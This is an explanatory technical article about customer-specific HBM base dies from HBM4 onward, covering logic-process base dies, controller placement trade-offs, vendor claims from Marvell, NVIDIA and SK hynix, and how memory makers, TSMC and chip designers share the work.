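# Custom HBM: customer-specific base dies from HBM4 onward

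## What the base die does and why HBM4 moved it to a logic process

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of several DRAM chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside a processor in the same package. DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is the ordinary working memory of computers and stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. HBM is used mainly in accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, because an accelerator's speed often depends on how fast data can reach it. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate production.

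The base die, the chip at the bottom of every HBM stack, carries signals between the memory chips and the processor. Through HBM3E, memory makers built it on the same kind of manufacturing process as the DRAM above it. For HBM4, which Samsung put into mass production in February 2026, Samsung and SK hynix switched to a logic process, the kind used for fast computing circuits. With HBM4E, due in volume in 2027, a base die can follow a single customer's design, which the industry calls custom HBM.

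### The parts of a stack

The upper chips, called core dies, hold the data. A 12-high HBM4 stack from Samsung has twelve 3-gigabyte core dies, for a total of 36 gigabytes. Through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical conductors through the silicon, link the core dies to one another and to the base die. The base die gathers the core dies' signals and sends them out through its PHY, the circuit that transmits and receives signals at each end of a link. The signals cross the interposer, a layer beneath the stack and the accelerator with much finer wiring than a circuit board, and reach a second PHY on the accelerator. That PHY connects to the memory controller, which turns requests for data into timed DRAM commands and keeps the stored data correct.

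When the accelerator needs a block of data, its memory controller works out where the block lies in the stack and issues commands to open that row of cells and read from it, spaced so the DRAM can keep up. The two PHYs carry the commands across the interposer, the base die passes them up the TSVs to the right core die, and the data return by the same route. The accelerator does all the scheduling. SK hynix said in its 2024 announcement of a partnership with the chipmaker TSMC, reproduced by TechPowerUp, that the base die connects to the GPU and the GPU controls the HBM.

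A DRAM process was good enough for a base die that mostly relayed signals, and the memory maker could use it without paying another manufacturer. DRAM processes are designed to make dense cells that hold their charge. Their transistors are larger and slower than those of a logic process, and they have fewer metal layers for wiring. These limits affected the base die's other functions. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026) give an example in *ISSCC 2026*, a review of that year's International Solid-State Circuits Conference for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The self-test circuit in Samsung's HBM3E had so little power and area that it could run only a small set of fixed test patterns.

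### Twice as many wires

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the HBM4 standard in April 2025. It doubled the data connection between stack and processor from 1,024 wires to 2,048. It also doubled the number of independent channels, the sections of the stack that a processor can address separately, from 16 to 32. The top speed in JEDEC's announcement is 8 gigabits per second (Gb/s) on each wire. To get the bandwidth of a stack in bytes, multiply the number of wires by the rate per wire and divide by 8, the number of bits in a byte:

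| Generation | Wires | Rate per wire | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.4 Gb/s | 1.20 TB/s |
| HBM4, JEDEC standard | 2,048 | 8 Gb/s | 2.05 TB/s |
| HBM4E, 2025 planning figure | 2,048 | 12 Gb/s | 3.07 TB/s |

The HBM3E rate is typical; Siemens (2026), which sells chip-design software, gives a range of 9.2 to 9.8 Gb/s. The rate on each wire fell in the HBM4 standard, so its whole bandwidth gain comes from the extra wires. HBM4E keeps the 2,048 wires and raises the rate on each to 12 Gb/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4, HBM4E*. The article reports on November 2025 presentations by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), and the chip-design firm GUC. It first gives the bandwidth at 12 Gb/s as 2 TB/s, which is the figure for 8 Gb/s, but later gives the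 correct figure of 3 TB/s.

Products have exceeded both numbers. In February, Samsung (2026) announced its commercial HBM4 at 11.7 Gb/s, or 3 TB/s per stack. On June 1, Samsung (2026) reported that it had begun shipping HBM4E samples rated at 14 Gb/s, or 3.6 TB/s, with speeds of up to 16 Gb/s possible. SK hynix followed within weeks with samples that also reach up to 16 Gb/s, according to TrendForce (2026), the news service of a Taiwanese market-research firm. At that rate, a stack would deliver 4.1 TB/s. The HBM4E figures are the makers' ratings for samples, and volume products may be slower.

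The extra wires make the base die harder to design. Each one needs its own transmitter and receiver and its own path from the TSVs to the edge of the chip, and the chip cannot be much larger than the core dies that rest on it. Designers can spread the wires over several layers of metal, but a DRAM process has few layers. Its bulkier transistors also leave less space between the wires' circuits. Tom's Hardware calls it "close to impossible" to route such a base die properly on a DRAM process. Memory makers could not easily switch to a logic process in their own factories. AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes* explained in 2024 that those factories lacked the equipment to make advanced logic chips economically, if they could make them at all.

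Micron seems to have built its HBM4 base die on a DRAM process, so "close to impossible" overstates the difficulty. Nation Thailand's *Samsung wins ‘world’s first’ battle in HBM4 race* reports that Micron uses a DRAM-based die of its own design, and Ahmad and colleagues also say the die uses the company's internal technology. It is a commercial product, since Micron's finance chief said in early 2026 that the year's HBM4 output had already sold out. The wire count did make a DRAM process awkward at HBM4's speeds. Micron too has reportedly turned to TSMC for HBM4E, where every wire runs faster still.

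The accelerator's side of the connection also needs more area and power. GUC, which designs PHYs for accelerators, puts the processor-side PHY for one HBM3E stack at 11 mm² and 6 watts, and for one HBM4E stack at 15 mm² and 9 watts. For an accelerator with eight stacks, the total would rise from 88 mm² and 48 watts to 120 mm² and 72 watts. The newer PHY is more efficient relative to its bandwidth, using 3 watts and 5 mm² per TB/s where the older one uses 5 watts and about 9 mm². These ratios match GUC's claims of 1.7 times the power efficiency and 1.8 times the area efficiency. They are a vendor's design figures, which GUC presented before it had tested its HBM4 PHY with real memory samples. The absolute figures still matter to accelerator designers, because the area PHYs occupy cannot hold computing circuits.

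### Lower voltage

Power gave the memory makers a second reason to switch. Whenever a digital signal changes from 0 to 1, the circuit has to charge up a wire and the transistors attached to it, and the energy this takes rises with the square of the voltage. Engineers write the switching power of a chip as

P = a × C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance that the circuit charges, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and a the share of the circuit that switches in each cycle. A modest cut in voltage thus saves a good deal of power, provided that the transistors still switch fast enough at the lower voltage. Those of a logic process do so more readily than those of a DRAM process.

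According to TrendForce's *TSMC Unveils Custom C-HBM4E Details* (2025), which relays a German report on the same TSMC event, HBM3E base dies run at 1.1 volts. TSMC's HBM4 base dies, on its 12-nanometre process N12, run at 0.8 volts, and its custom HBM4E base dies, on the 3-nanometre process N3P, at 0.75. (The nanometre names label process generations; a smaller number means a newer and denser one.) TSMC claims about 1.5 times the power efficiency of the DRAM-process die for the first and 2 times for the second. The formula gives a rough check:

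| Base die | Voltage | Gain from V² alone | TSMC's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E, DRAM process | 1.1 V | 1 | 1 |
| HBM4, N12 | 0.8 V | (1.1 ÷ 0.8)² = 1.9 | about 1.5 |
| Custom HBM4E, N3P | 0.75 V | (1.1 ÷ 0.75)² = 2.2 | 2 |

Both claimed gains are smaller than the lower voltage alone would give. That is believable because part of a chip's power is leakage, which flows whether or not anything switches, and some circuits may stay on a higher supply. Moving from N12 to N3P lowers the voltage from 0.8 to 0.75 volts, which should save a factor of 1.14, but TSMC's two figures imply 1.33. Smaller transistors with less capacitance to charge could account for the difference. But the N3P die also has more on it, including the memory controller, so the comparison may not be like for like.

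These figures cover only the base die, so doubling its efficiency does not halve the power of the stack. The core dies remain DRAM, and JEDEC's standard sets the core supply at 1.0 or 1.05 volts, while it allows 0.7 to 0.9 volts for the signalling supply.

### Samsung's HBM4 chip

Samsung has given the fullest public account of a logic-process base die, and was the only one of the three memory makers to present a technical paper on HBM4 at the 2026 conference. According to Ahmad and colleagues, who report the paper's contents, the chip is a 12-high, 36-gigabyte stack with a base die on Samsung's own 4-nanometre logic process. Its signalling supply is 0.75 volts, down from 1.1 volts in Samsung's HBM3E. The stack ran at 11 Gb/s per wire with a core supply below 1 volt, and reached 13 Gb/s, or 3.3 TB/s, at higher voltages. Ahmad and colleagues call 13 Gb/s more than double the JEDEC rate, which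 they give as 6.4 Gb/s, but it is about 1.6 times the 8 Gb/s in JEDEC's own announcement.

The base die's contribution to that speed is unclear because Samsung changed the core dies too. They moved ahead two DRAM generations, to the one called 1c, and the smaller cells left room for many more TSVs. Samsung also added circuits that correct for small differences between the dies. One of them measures the delay on each channel after power-up and compensates for it, which alone raised the data rate from 7.8 to 9.4 Gb/s. The paper reports results for a stack with a 4-nanometre base die, but not for an otherwise identical stack with a base die made on a DRAM process.

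The self-test circuit is a clearer example of the logic process making room for a function that the older base die could not hold. On the HBM3E base die, the circuit could run only its fixed patterns. On the 4-nanometre die, it can issue every row and column command in the JEDEC standard, at any clock edge and at full interface speed. Engineers can therefore program it to imitate the access patterns of a real workload and find weak stacks earlier in production.

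Ahmad and colleagues judge that Samsung's 4-nanometre base die also costs more than SK hynix's 12-nanometre one, made by TSMC, or Micron's, made in-house, even if Samsung's foundry division gives its memory division a discount. They still rate SK hynix ahead on reliability and stability, although Samsung's base die is the most advanced of the three.

### Base-die processes by generation

Samsung has announced its base-die processes for HBM4 and HBM4E, and its head of memory development, Hwang Sang-jun, has named the one for HBM5. SK hynix said in 2024 that it would use a TSMC logic process for HBM4, but the information on exact processes comes from Korean press reports, which TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026) collects.

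| Memory maker | HBM4 | HBM4E | HBM5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | own 4 nm (announced) | own 4 nm (announced) | own 2 nm (executive's statement) |
| SK hynix | TSMC (announced), 12 nm (press) | TSMC 3 nm, perhaps also 12 nm (press) | not public |
| Micron | own DRAM-based process (press) | TSMC (press) | not public |

Korean reports differ slightly on SK hynix's plans for the HBM4E base die. In one, the company is expected to keep 12 nanometres for mainstream servers and reserve 3 nanometres for the most demanding accelerators. In another, an unnamed industry source expects 3 nanometres to dominate. Samsung is staying at 4 nanometres, expecting to get more out of a process it already knows. It says its HBM4E samples are 16% more energy-efficient than its HBM4 with the same core-die and base-die processes, and attributes the gain to low-power design and better packaging.

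TSMC told Tom's Hardware in 2026 that more advanced logic in the base die will help it raise data rates. In November 2026 it gave more specific manufacturing plans for HBM4E and HBM5 base dies, according to Schilling's *HBM4E und HBM5* in Hardwareluxx. Such plans can change. In 2024 TSMC offered a 5-nanometre HBM4 base die alongside the 12-nanometre one, and some expected memory makers to use it for stacks bonded directly on top of a processor. By November 2025 neither TSMC nor its partners were mentioning the 5-nanometre version.

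### A logic process does not make a base die custom

The move to a logic process and the move to customer-specific base dies are separate changes, though both concern the same chip and arrived within about a year of each other. Samsung's HBM4 has a 4-nanometre logic base die but is still standard HBM. It uses the JEDEC interface, the wide connection that any compliant memory and processor can share, so Samsung can sell the same stack to anyone. Tom's Hardware expects that standard HBM4E will often use base dies carried over from HBM4. A new kind of base die can also be standard. JEDEC is preparing SPHBM4, a standard that puts the same DRAM dies on a different base die with fewer connections so that the stack can go on a cheaper substrate. Because the interface is public, every supplier can build to it.

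Custom HBM has a base die designed for one customer's accelerator. Kwon (2026), in *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계*, an article for the Korean outlet iNews24, distinguishes it by its interface and control functions, which designers tailor to the customer's chip. Kwon's example is NVHBM, which NVIDIA announced in August 2026, with a base die designed for NVIDIA's products and the memory controller inside the stack.

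## What a custom base die changes, and what it gains and costs

A custom base die carries the same core dies as a standard one, but its own design can differ slightly or substantially. The smallest change keeps the JEDEC interface and adds circuits behind it. A larger one moves the memory controller from the accelerator into the base die and replaces the JEDEC interface with a die-to-die (D2D) link, a narrower and faster connection between two chips in a package. NVHBM and a design that the chip company Marvell announced in 2024 both work this way. The largest change also puts computing circuits in the base die, so that the stack does part of the accelerator's arithmetic.

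Tom's Hardware credits the first approach to Rambus, which designs memory controllers. Extra logic or a cache in the base die could add speed or features, and accelerators could keep using the standard interface as long as the stack followed the HBM4E protocol. The base die has room for such circuits, since Samsung described most of a standard one as passive wiring at the Hot Chips conference in 2026, according to ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Samsung proposed using some of the space for SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, to replace faulty DRAM cells. Stacks now rely on a limited number of spare cells in the core dies, whereas all the channels could share the SRAM. Samsung also plans sensors for temperature, voltage and ageing, and connections from the base die's outer edge to additional memory. It intends all these features for base dies that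 also have a D2D link, though sensors and repair circuits do not obviously need one.

### One read request, two routes

Suppose a computing circuit on the accelerator needs 32 bytes from memory. In standard HBM, the accelerator's memory controller waits until the right bank, a section of a core die, is free. If another row in that bank is open, the controller closes it. It then sends an "activate" command to open the row it needs and a "read" command to fetch the data. Each command crosses the interposer separately. When the 32 bytes come back, the controller checks them for errors before passing them on.

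With the controller in the base die, the accelerator sends a single packet over the D2D link, containing a read request and the address. The base die works out the location, queues the request, and issues the same activate and read commands up the TSVs to the core die. The base die then checks the data and sends it back to the accelerator in a second packet. No DRAM command crosses the interposer, and the accelerator no longer has to follow the DRAM's timing rules or track which banks are busy.

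A request now has to cross the link before the controller can act on it, and the reply has to cross back. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) simulates this arrangement with a link that takes 10 nanoseconds each way. Reads on an otherwise idle stack took 20 to 23 nanoseconds longer, about a tenth of the 200 nanoseconds that another simulation study assumes for an HBM access.

### The simulated trade-off

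Yogananda and Li, of the University of California, Riverside, divided an HBM4 controller into its main functions and compared four ways of placing them. One keeps the whole controller on the accelerator. Another moves only maintenance to the base die, mainly refreshing cells before their charge leaks away and protecting rows from disturbance when the accelerator opens neighbouring rows too often. The other two use a D2D link and place either the scheduling or the whole controller in the base die.

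| Per stack | All on accelerator | Maintenance in base die | Scheduling in base die | All in base die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator area saved | 0 | 0.24 mm² | 15.58 mm² | 16.85 mm² |
| Shoreline saved | 0 | 0 | 61% | 61% |
| Base-die area added | 0 | 0.24 mm² | 5.85 mm² | 7.06 mm² |
| Change in base-die power* | 0 | +0.12 W | +1.77 W | +1.94 W |
| Hottest DRAM* | 85.0 °C | 85.3 °C | 89.1 °C | 89.5 °C |
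| Delay added to a read | 0 | 0 | 20–23 ns | 20–23 ns |

*For a 16-high stack reading continuously, with a link that uses 0.6 picojoules per bit.

Moving maintenance has almost no downside, but it gains little. It frees 1.6% of command slots in a 16-high stack and raises bandwidth by less than 0.2%. The full move saves 16.85 mm², of which 15.07 mm² comes from replacing the PHY with the D2D link and only 1.79 mm² from removing controller circuits and their memory. Yogananda and Li also tested the same link with the controller still on the accelerator, and bandwidth stayed within 0.3% of the standard arrangement. Putting the controller in the stack also helps when two compute dies share the memory, because neither needs its own controller and wide PHY.

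The 7.06 mm² added to the base die doesn't account for the area saved by removing the die's own wide PHY, which is no longer needed. Samsung describes this PHY as the largest block on a standard base die, so the die could end up smaller overall.

All of these numbers come from a model. Yogananda and Li simulated the DRAM's timing and took the size of the wide PHY from published estimates. They designed the controller circuits in an old 45-nanometre process and scaled the results to 14 nanometres. A 3-nanometre controller would be smaller, but the link accounts for most of the result, and its properties come from published designs.

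### Shoreline

An accelerator has a limited length of edge, its shoreline, along which to place connections. The wide PHY in the simulation takes up 8 mm of it per stack and carries 2.05 terabits per second (Tb/s) for every millimetre. The D2D link carries 10.5 Tb/s per millimetre, counting both directions. The share of shoreline saved is

S = 1 − k × (density of the wide interface ÷ density of the link)

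where k is the link's capacity in both directions together, divided by the stack's peak bandwidth. The JEDEC data wires carry reads and writes in turn, but a D2D link has separate wires for each direction. To handle all reads or all writes at full speed, it needs the full bandwidth both ways, so k is 2:

S = 1 − 2 × 2.05 ÷ 10.5 = 0.61

The 8 mm per stack shrinks to about 3.1 mm. The saving falls sharply as the memory gets faster, because a faster JEDEC interface carries more data over the same edge, while the D2D link has to take up more edge to match it. Yogananda and Li calculate a saving of 37% at 13 Gb/s per wire. The same formula gives 22% at 16 Gb/s, the speed of the fastest HBM4E samples. A denser link would save more. Marvell (2025) offers one with more than 30 Tb/s per millimetre, which would save about 78% at 13 Gb/s if Marvell's figure also counts both directions.

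### Energy and heat

The wide interface uses 0.9 picojoules (pJ) per bit of data delivered, counting both ends. A D2D link can use less energy per transmitted bit and still use more overall, because it also has to carry addresses and packet headers. In the simulation, a 32-byte read needs a 16-byte description of the request and an 8-byte header on the way out, and another 8-byte header with the reply. The link therefore transmits 64 bytes to deliver 32 bytes of data, so it uses less energy than the wide interface only if it needs less than 0.45 pJ per transmitted bit.

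| Link | Energy per bit on the wire | Energy per useful bit | Against the wide interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured 3 nm link | 0.6 pJ | 1.2 pJ | 33% more |
| Target for an industry-standard link | 0.3 pJ | 0.6 pJ | 33% less |
| 5 nm research circuit | 0.19 pJ | 0.38 pJ | 58% less |

UCIe is the industry standard for connecting chips from different companies within a package. The 0.3 pJ target may be optimistic for the fastest links. *Beyond Capacity* (2026), a study that uses UCIe to connect memory stacks, puts the standard's high-speed targets at about 0.5 to 0.6 pJ per bit. A link at either value would use more energy than the interface it replaces.

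Part of that energy becomes heat directly under the DRAM. With the 0.6 pJ link, the base die draws 1.94 watts more than before, and the hottest DRAM die in a 16-high stack warms from 85 to 89.5 °C. With the 0.3 pJ link, the base die draws 0.96 watts less and the DRAM cools to 82.8 °C. Base-die power and DRAM temperature would stay the same at 0.4 pJ. This is slightly below the 0.45 pJ at which the link itself uses as much energy as before, because the base die also powers the controller. Hotter cells lose their charge faster and must be refreshed more often, which takes time away from reads and writes. The operating limit in the study is 95 °C.

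The link also concentrates its heat. Yogananda and Li's figures imply that the 0.6 pJ link dissipates about 5.6 watts in 4.93 mm² of the base die, or 1.1 watts per square millimetre, compared with about 0.2 watts per square millimetre for a wide PHY of 20 mm². The simulation may understate such hot spots because it uses a single thermal resistance between the base die and the hottest DRAM die. Samsung expects a similar problem even in standard HBM, where it projects that the interface's power density will rise from 0.5 watts per square millimetre in HBM4E to more than 2.0 in HBM5. It proposes a dedicated block to carry the heat away.

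### The vendors' claims

Marvell, which designs custom accelerators for cloud companies, announced its custom HBM architecture on December 10, 2024 (Marvell, 2024). NVIDIA's claims are about NVHBM, and it also plans to use that technology in its own future GPUs. Most of the figures from both companies are "up to" values.

| Quantity | Marvell | NVIDIA | From Yogananda and Li's model |
|---|---|---|---|
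| PHY area on accelerator | no figure | 67% less | 67–75% less |
| Interface power | 70% less | no figure | 33% more to 58% less |
| Total HBM power | no figure | 15% less | not modelled |
| Accelerator area recovered | 25% | 25% or 30% | 16.85 mm² per stack |
| Bandwidth per stack | no figure | 30% more | unchanged |
| Number of stacks | 33% more | no figure | not modelled |

NVIDIA's PHY figure is the best supported of its NVHBM claims. Replacing a 20 mm² wide PHY with the 4.93 mm² link in the simulation saves 75% of the area, and replacing the 15 mm² PHY that GUC gives for HBM4E saves 67%. NVIDIA's number covers "PHY and support area", so the exact match may be a coincidence. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) also finds that this is the only NVHBM claim outsiders can check, since it follows from the number of pins, and adds that NVIDIA has not disclosed the baseline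 for the others.

The claims about total accelerator area are harder to reproduce. In *AMMA*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) put the package of NVIDIA's Rubin accelerator at about 2,568 mm², with its two compute dies filling 67% of that, or about 1,720 mm². Saving 16.85 mm² for each of Rubin's eight stacks would free 135 mm², about 8% of the compute dies' area. NVIDIA's technical description gives both 25% and 30%, and illustrates the gain with a compute die that expands into freed package space around it. NVIDIA might be counting only the part of the die that does computing, or an accelerator with more memory for its size. Marvell's 25% is also the company's own figure, and it says the number depends on the accelerator's design.

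Nothing in the simulation supports 30% more bandwidth. Moving the controller doesn't change the TSVs or core dies, so they deliver data at the same rate. NVIDIA could still get more bandwidth from a stack if the DRAM can run faster than the JEDEC interface allows, which Yogananda and Li did not test. The size of the gain also depends on what "standard HBM4E" means. Against the 2025 planning figure of 12 Gb/s per wire, 30% more is equivalent to 15.6 Gb/s, but the fastest standard HBM4E samples already reach 16 Gb/s.

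Marvell's 70% cut in interface power would leave 0.27 pJ per useful bit. To reach that with the simulation's packet sizes, the link would have to use 0.135 pJ per bit, less than any link that Yogananda and Li model. Longer packets would relax that requirement, because each header would serve more data. Marvell may also have started from a less efficient interface, since it made the claim before JEDEC had published HBM4. A slide described in Tom's Hardware's *Marvell develops custom HBM memory solutions* (2024) lists 5 Tb/s per millimetre of shoreline for standard HBM and 20 for Marvell's link. The simulation uses 2.05 and 10.5, so the two sets of figures clearly do not share a baseline.

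A smaller interface also doesn't automatically make room for 33% more stacks, because the base die can be wider than its interface. Two simulation studies use a 121 mm² base die, which would be 11 mm wide if square, already wider than its 8 mm PHY. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*, by an executive of the chip-link company Eliyan, puts the limit on a silicon interposer at two stacks per 25 mm of die edge, because each stack has to sit right beside the processor. A designer would need to place the extra stacks outside that single row, or use the freed die edge for other connections.

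NVIDIA's 15% reduction in HBM power is larger than the interface alone could provide. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) estimates that an HBM4 read uses 6.73 pJ per bit at 8 Gb/s, based on a model built from measurements of HBM chips. The whole wide interface, including the accelerator's end, uses 0.9 pJ per bit, so even eliminating that energy would save only about 13%. A newer process and lower voltage in the base die could supply some of the rest. The comparison is rough because the two studies may also define "HBM power" differently.

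NVIDIA calculates from that 15% saving that a one-gigawatt data centre could hold up to 15,000 more accelerators of 2,000 watts each. A gigawatt would power 500,000 such accelerators, so the gain is 3%, or about 60 watts each. If 60 watts is 15% of the HBM's power, the HBM draws 400 watts, a fifth of the accelerator's total. Those figures are plausible. A roadmap reported by Wccftech allows up to 80 watts for an HBM4E stack, at which five stacks would draw 400 watts and eight would draw 640. In Rubin, according to Yu and colleagues, the compute dies take 73% of the design power, leaving 27% for the memory and everything else. However, NVIDIA's calculation gives the entire gigawatt to accelerators, with none for cooling, networking or other processors. A real data centre would hold fewer accelerators, so a 3% gain would add fewer than 15,000.

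### Computing in the base die

SK hynix describes custom HBM chiefly as the third approach, moving some of the GPU's computing functions into the base die. At the SEMICON Taiwan trade show in 2026, it said this could speed up language models by up to 5.15 times, according to DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix touts up to 5.15x inference gains with custom HBM* (2026). Academic simulations give more detail about where such gains might come from.

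Yu and colleagues concentrate on attention, the step in which a language model relates the token (a word or piece of a word) it is processing to all the earlier ones. For each new token, the accelerator has to read stored data about all the preceding text, but it does little arithmetic on each byte. They calculate that a common form of attention needs 32 operations per byte, while Rubin can perform 795 in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte, so most of its computing circuits sit idle.

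The AMMA design by Yu and colleagues removes the GPU's compute dies from the package and fills it with 16 HBM4 stacks, each with arithmetic circuits in its base die. Die-to-die links connect the stacks in a four-by-four grid. The package has twice the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin GPU, and in simulation it runs attention 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as Rubin on two models, Qwen3 and Llama 4. Much of that speedup comes from the additional stacks. Compared with two Rubins, which together match its bandwidth, AMMA is only 1.1 times as fast on a text of a million tokens, although the two Rubins use 2.8 times as much energy. The researchers projected Rubin's performance from measurements of an older GPU, the H100. Samsung's semiconductor business partly funded the work.

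AMMA is slower than Rubin when a model needs more arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 uses a form of attention with about eight times as many operations per byte, and on long texts Rubin runs it up to 2.9 times as fast as AMMA does. A version of AMMA with four times the computing power is faster than Rubin, but its circuits fill 92 mm² of the 121 mm² base die, compared with 52 mm² in the basic version.

Heat may be a tighter limit than area. The arithmetic circuits, buffers and internal connections of the basic version draw 6.3 watts per base die. At the thermal resistance that Yogananda and Li use for a 16-high stack, this would warm the hottest DRAM by about 15 °C, enough to take it from their starting point of 85 °C past the 95 °C limit. The more powerful version draws nearly 13 watts and would warm it by 30 °C. AMMA's stacks might start out cooler because they have no GPU beside them. Samsung also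 names limited area and rising heat as the main obstacles to computing in the base die.

The TokenStack design (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the heat problem by putting most of the arithmetic in the top DRAM layers, nearest the heat sink, instead of in the base die. The base die holds the memory controller and only 1.53 mm² of other circuits, which move, compress and coordinate data between the layers. This arrangement reduces memory capacity, because arithmetic circuits take up about half the area of each layer that has them. In simulations with four models and four records of real user requests, TokenStack produced on average 1.62 times as many tokens per second as AttAcc, an earlier research design with computing in memory. The ratio ranged from 1.03, for a small model whose data AttAcc could already hold, to 2.32. For one large model, TokenStack used 30 to 47% less energy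 per token.

Both designs need software that knows where data is stored in the stack. Tom's Hardware warns that without changes to compilers, drivers and operating systems, computing circuits in the base die would go unused. In one TokenStack test, arranging the data to suit the circuits gave the largest single improvement. Together with compression and the rules for moving and copying data, it roughly doubled throughput compared with the hardware alone.

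## Who designs, makes and buys custom base dies

An accelerator designer that puts its own circuits in the base die takes over part of the memory maker's job. According to TrendForce analyst Wang Yuqi, cited in *英伟达要生产定制化NVHBM?* (郑, 2026), each memory maker designs its own base die for standard HBM and either makes it in-house or orders it from TSMC. For custom HBM, Wang expects memory makers and chip designers to develop the die together, with TSMC as a possible manufacturer.

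### The work on one stack

Memory makers used to build a product and then sell it. For custom HBM, they take an order before they start designing, according to Kim Joung-ho of KAIST, a Korean research university. He adds that the designs for NVIDIA, AMD and Google all differ. In SK hynix's work for NVIDIA, the customer sets the requirements, TSMC makes the base die and handles the packaging, and SK hynix stacks the memory. TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026) relays this account from the Korean outlet Sisa Week.

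The companies share the work of designing the base die itself. For NVHBM, NVIDIA supplies the memory controller, but each memory maker has to connect it to its own DRAM and check that the two work together. In *미증유의 길 들어선 메모리…HBM도 '고객과 설계하는 시대'* (박, 2026), Yoon Ji-won, also of KAIST, said that memory makers still lead most of this work and that chip designers are at the stage of making requests. In 2025, sources of Taiwan's Commercial Times thought that memory makers lacked the circuit designs and experience for a complex logic die. Both views may be right, because connecting the DRAM and designing a controller take different skills.

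The design takes about ten months, according to a report in the Korean trade publication The Elec, summarised in TrendForce's *Samsung’s Custom HBM4E Design Reportedly Aimed for Mid-2026* (2026). Engineers spend 60 to 70% of that time placing and connecting the circuits on the chip, then send the finished design to the foundry. That leaves three or four months at the start to work out the logic, including whatever the customer wants to add.

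A customer has to qualify each supplier's stacks in two sets of tests, one for performance with the accelerator and one in CoWoS, the TSMC packaging that places the stacks and the accelerator side by side. NVIDIA plans a single NVHBM design that several memory makers will validate and sell, and says this will reduce the work of integrating and qualifying their stacks.

Custom base dies make it harder to assign responsibility for faults. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that HBM is the most common cause of GPU failures in data from large cloud companies. In standard HBM, the JEDEC interface separates the memory maker's product from the accelerator designer's controller, so engineers can test each side against a public specification. An NVHBM stack that returns wrong data might have a bad DRAM cell, an error in NVIDIA's controller or a manufacturing defect in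 a base die from TSMC. The companies have not disclosed how they would split the cost. Yoon advises memory makers to agree with customers on which areas of the die will hold the customer's circuits and which the memory maker will design.

### The memory makers and Marvell

SK hynix has no advanced logic foundry of its own and has worked with TSMC on base dies since their 2024 agreement. SK hynix's chief development officer, Ahn Hyun, said at TSMC's 2026 technology symposium that the company would move beyond standard HBM to custom products (SK hynix, 2026). On its October 28 earnings call, SK hynix said it was working on custom projects with major customers but did not name them, according to *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행"* (박, 2026). The Korea Economic Daily predicted in 2025 that SK hynix's first custom product would come out in the second half of 2026, according to TrendForce's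 *SK hynix Reportedly Leads Custom HBM4E Push with NVIDIA, Microsoft* (2025).

Samsung can make the core dies, the base die and the package itself, and presents this as its main advantage. It told investors in October that its 4-nanometre HBM4 base die had the best yield (the share of chips that work) in its foundry's history, although mass production was at an early stage. The Elec reports that Samsung has run separate teams for standard and custom HBM since HBM4 and recently added 250 engineers for custom projects aimed at Google, Meta and NVIDIA. The logic designer who had led Samsung's custom HBM development was promoted to vice president in November 2026, according to 이 (2026), in *삼성, HBM값 하락 대비 고심...'커스텀 설계'로 수익성 방어키로*.

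Samsung has announced a 4-nanometre process for HBM4E, but Korean press reports from January and November 2026 describe custom HBM4E base dies at both 4 and 2 nanometres, depending on the customer. The announcement may cover only the standard product. Samsung will also reportedly use TSMC for some of its NVHBM base dies, at NVIDIA's request.

Micron is changing more at once than its rivals. According to the Korean outlet B!z Watch, it kept a DRAM process for its HBM4 base die to hold down costs. For HBM4E, its operations chief, Manish Bhatia, confirmed in May 2026 that it expects TSMC to make the base dies for both standard and custom versions. Micron is also moving the core dies to a new DRAM generation. Its first HBM4E will have the JEDEC interface and enter volume production in 2027. Sumit Sadana, another Micron executive, said in August that Micron would develop custom versions with customers.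 B!z Watch reports that industry observers place Micron behind the two Korean companies in custom HBM, but an industry source told The Elec that all three were about level in developing HBM4E.

Marvell designs the custom interface between stack and accelerator for its chip customers, but makes neither memory nor base dies. In December 2024 it announced a collaboration with all three memory makers. In a video interview Marvell published that month, Sunny Kang, a vice president at SK hynix, said a memory maker would take part because the industry had not yet defined HBM5 and custom HBM was the way to keep improving in the meantime. Marvell's post on the interview names the memory makers but no buyer for the design.

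### NVIDIA's two roles

NVIDIA announced NVHBM as an addition to NVLink Fusion, its programme for connecting other companies' accelerators and processors to NVIDIA's networking and server racks. Customers in that programme would all get the same NVIDIA base-die design, so NVHBM is customised for a platform more than for a single buyer. In *NVHBM is not a memory revolution*, Weng (2026) describes NVHBM as a managed form of existing custom HBM, through which NVIDIA extends its influence from GPUs to the memory of other companies' chips.

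When NVIDIA announced NVHBM, it did not name the future GPUs that will share the technology. The best evidence for a particular GPU is the company's product roadmap, which in 2025 listed "next-gen HBM" for Feynman, the generation planned for 2028. *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that NVIDIA changed the entry to custom HBM in 2026. Mujtaba thinks the memory could be a version of HBM4E or HBM5. It would make sense for Feynman to use the NVHBM technology, but NVIDIA has not said so.

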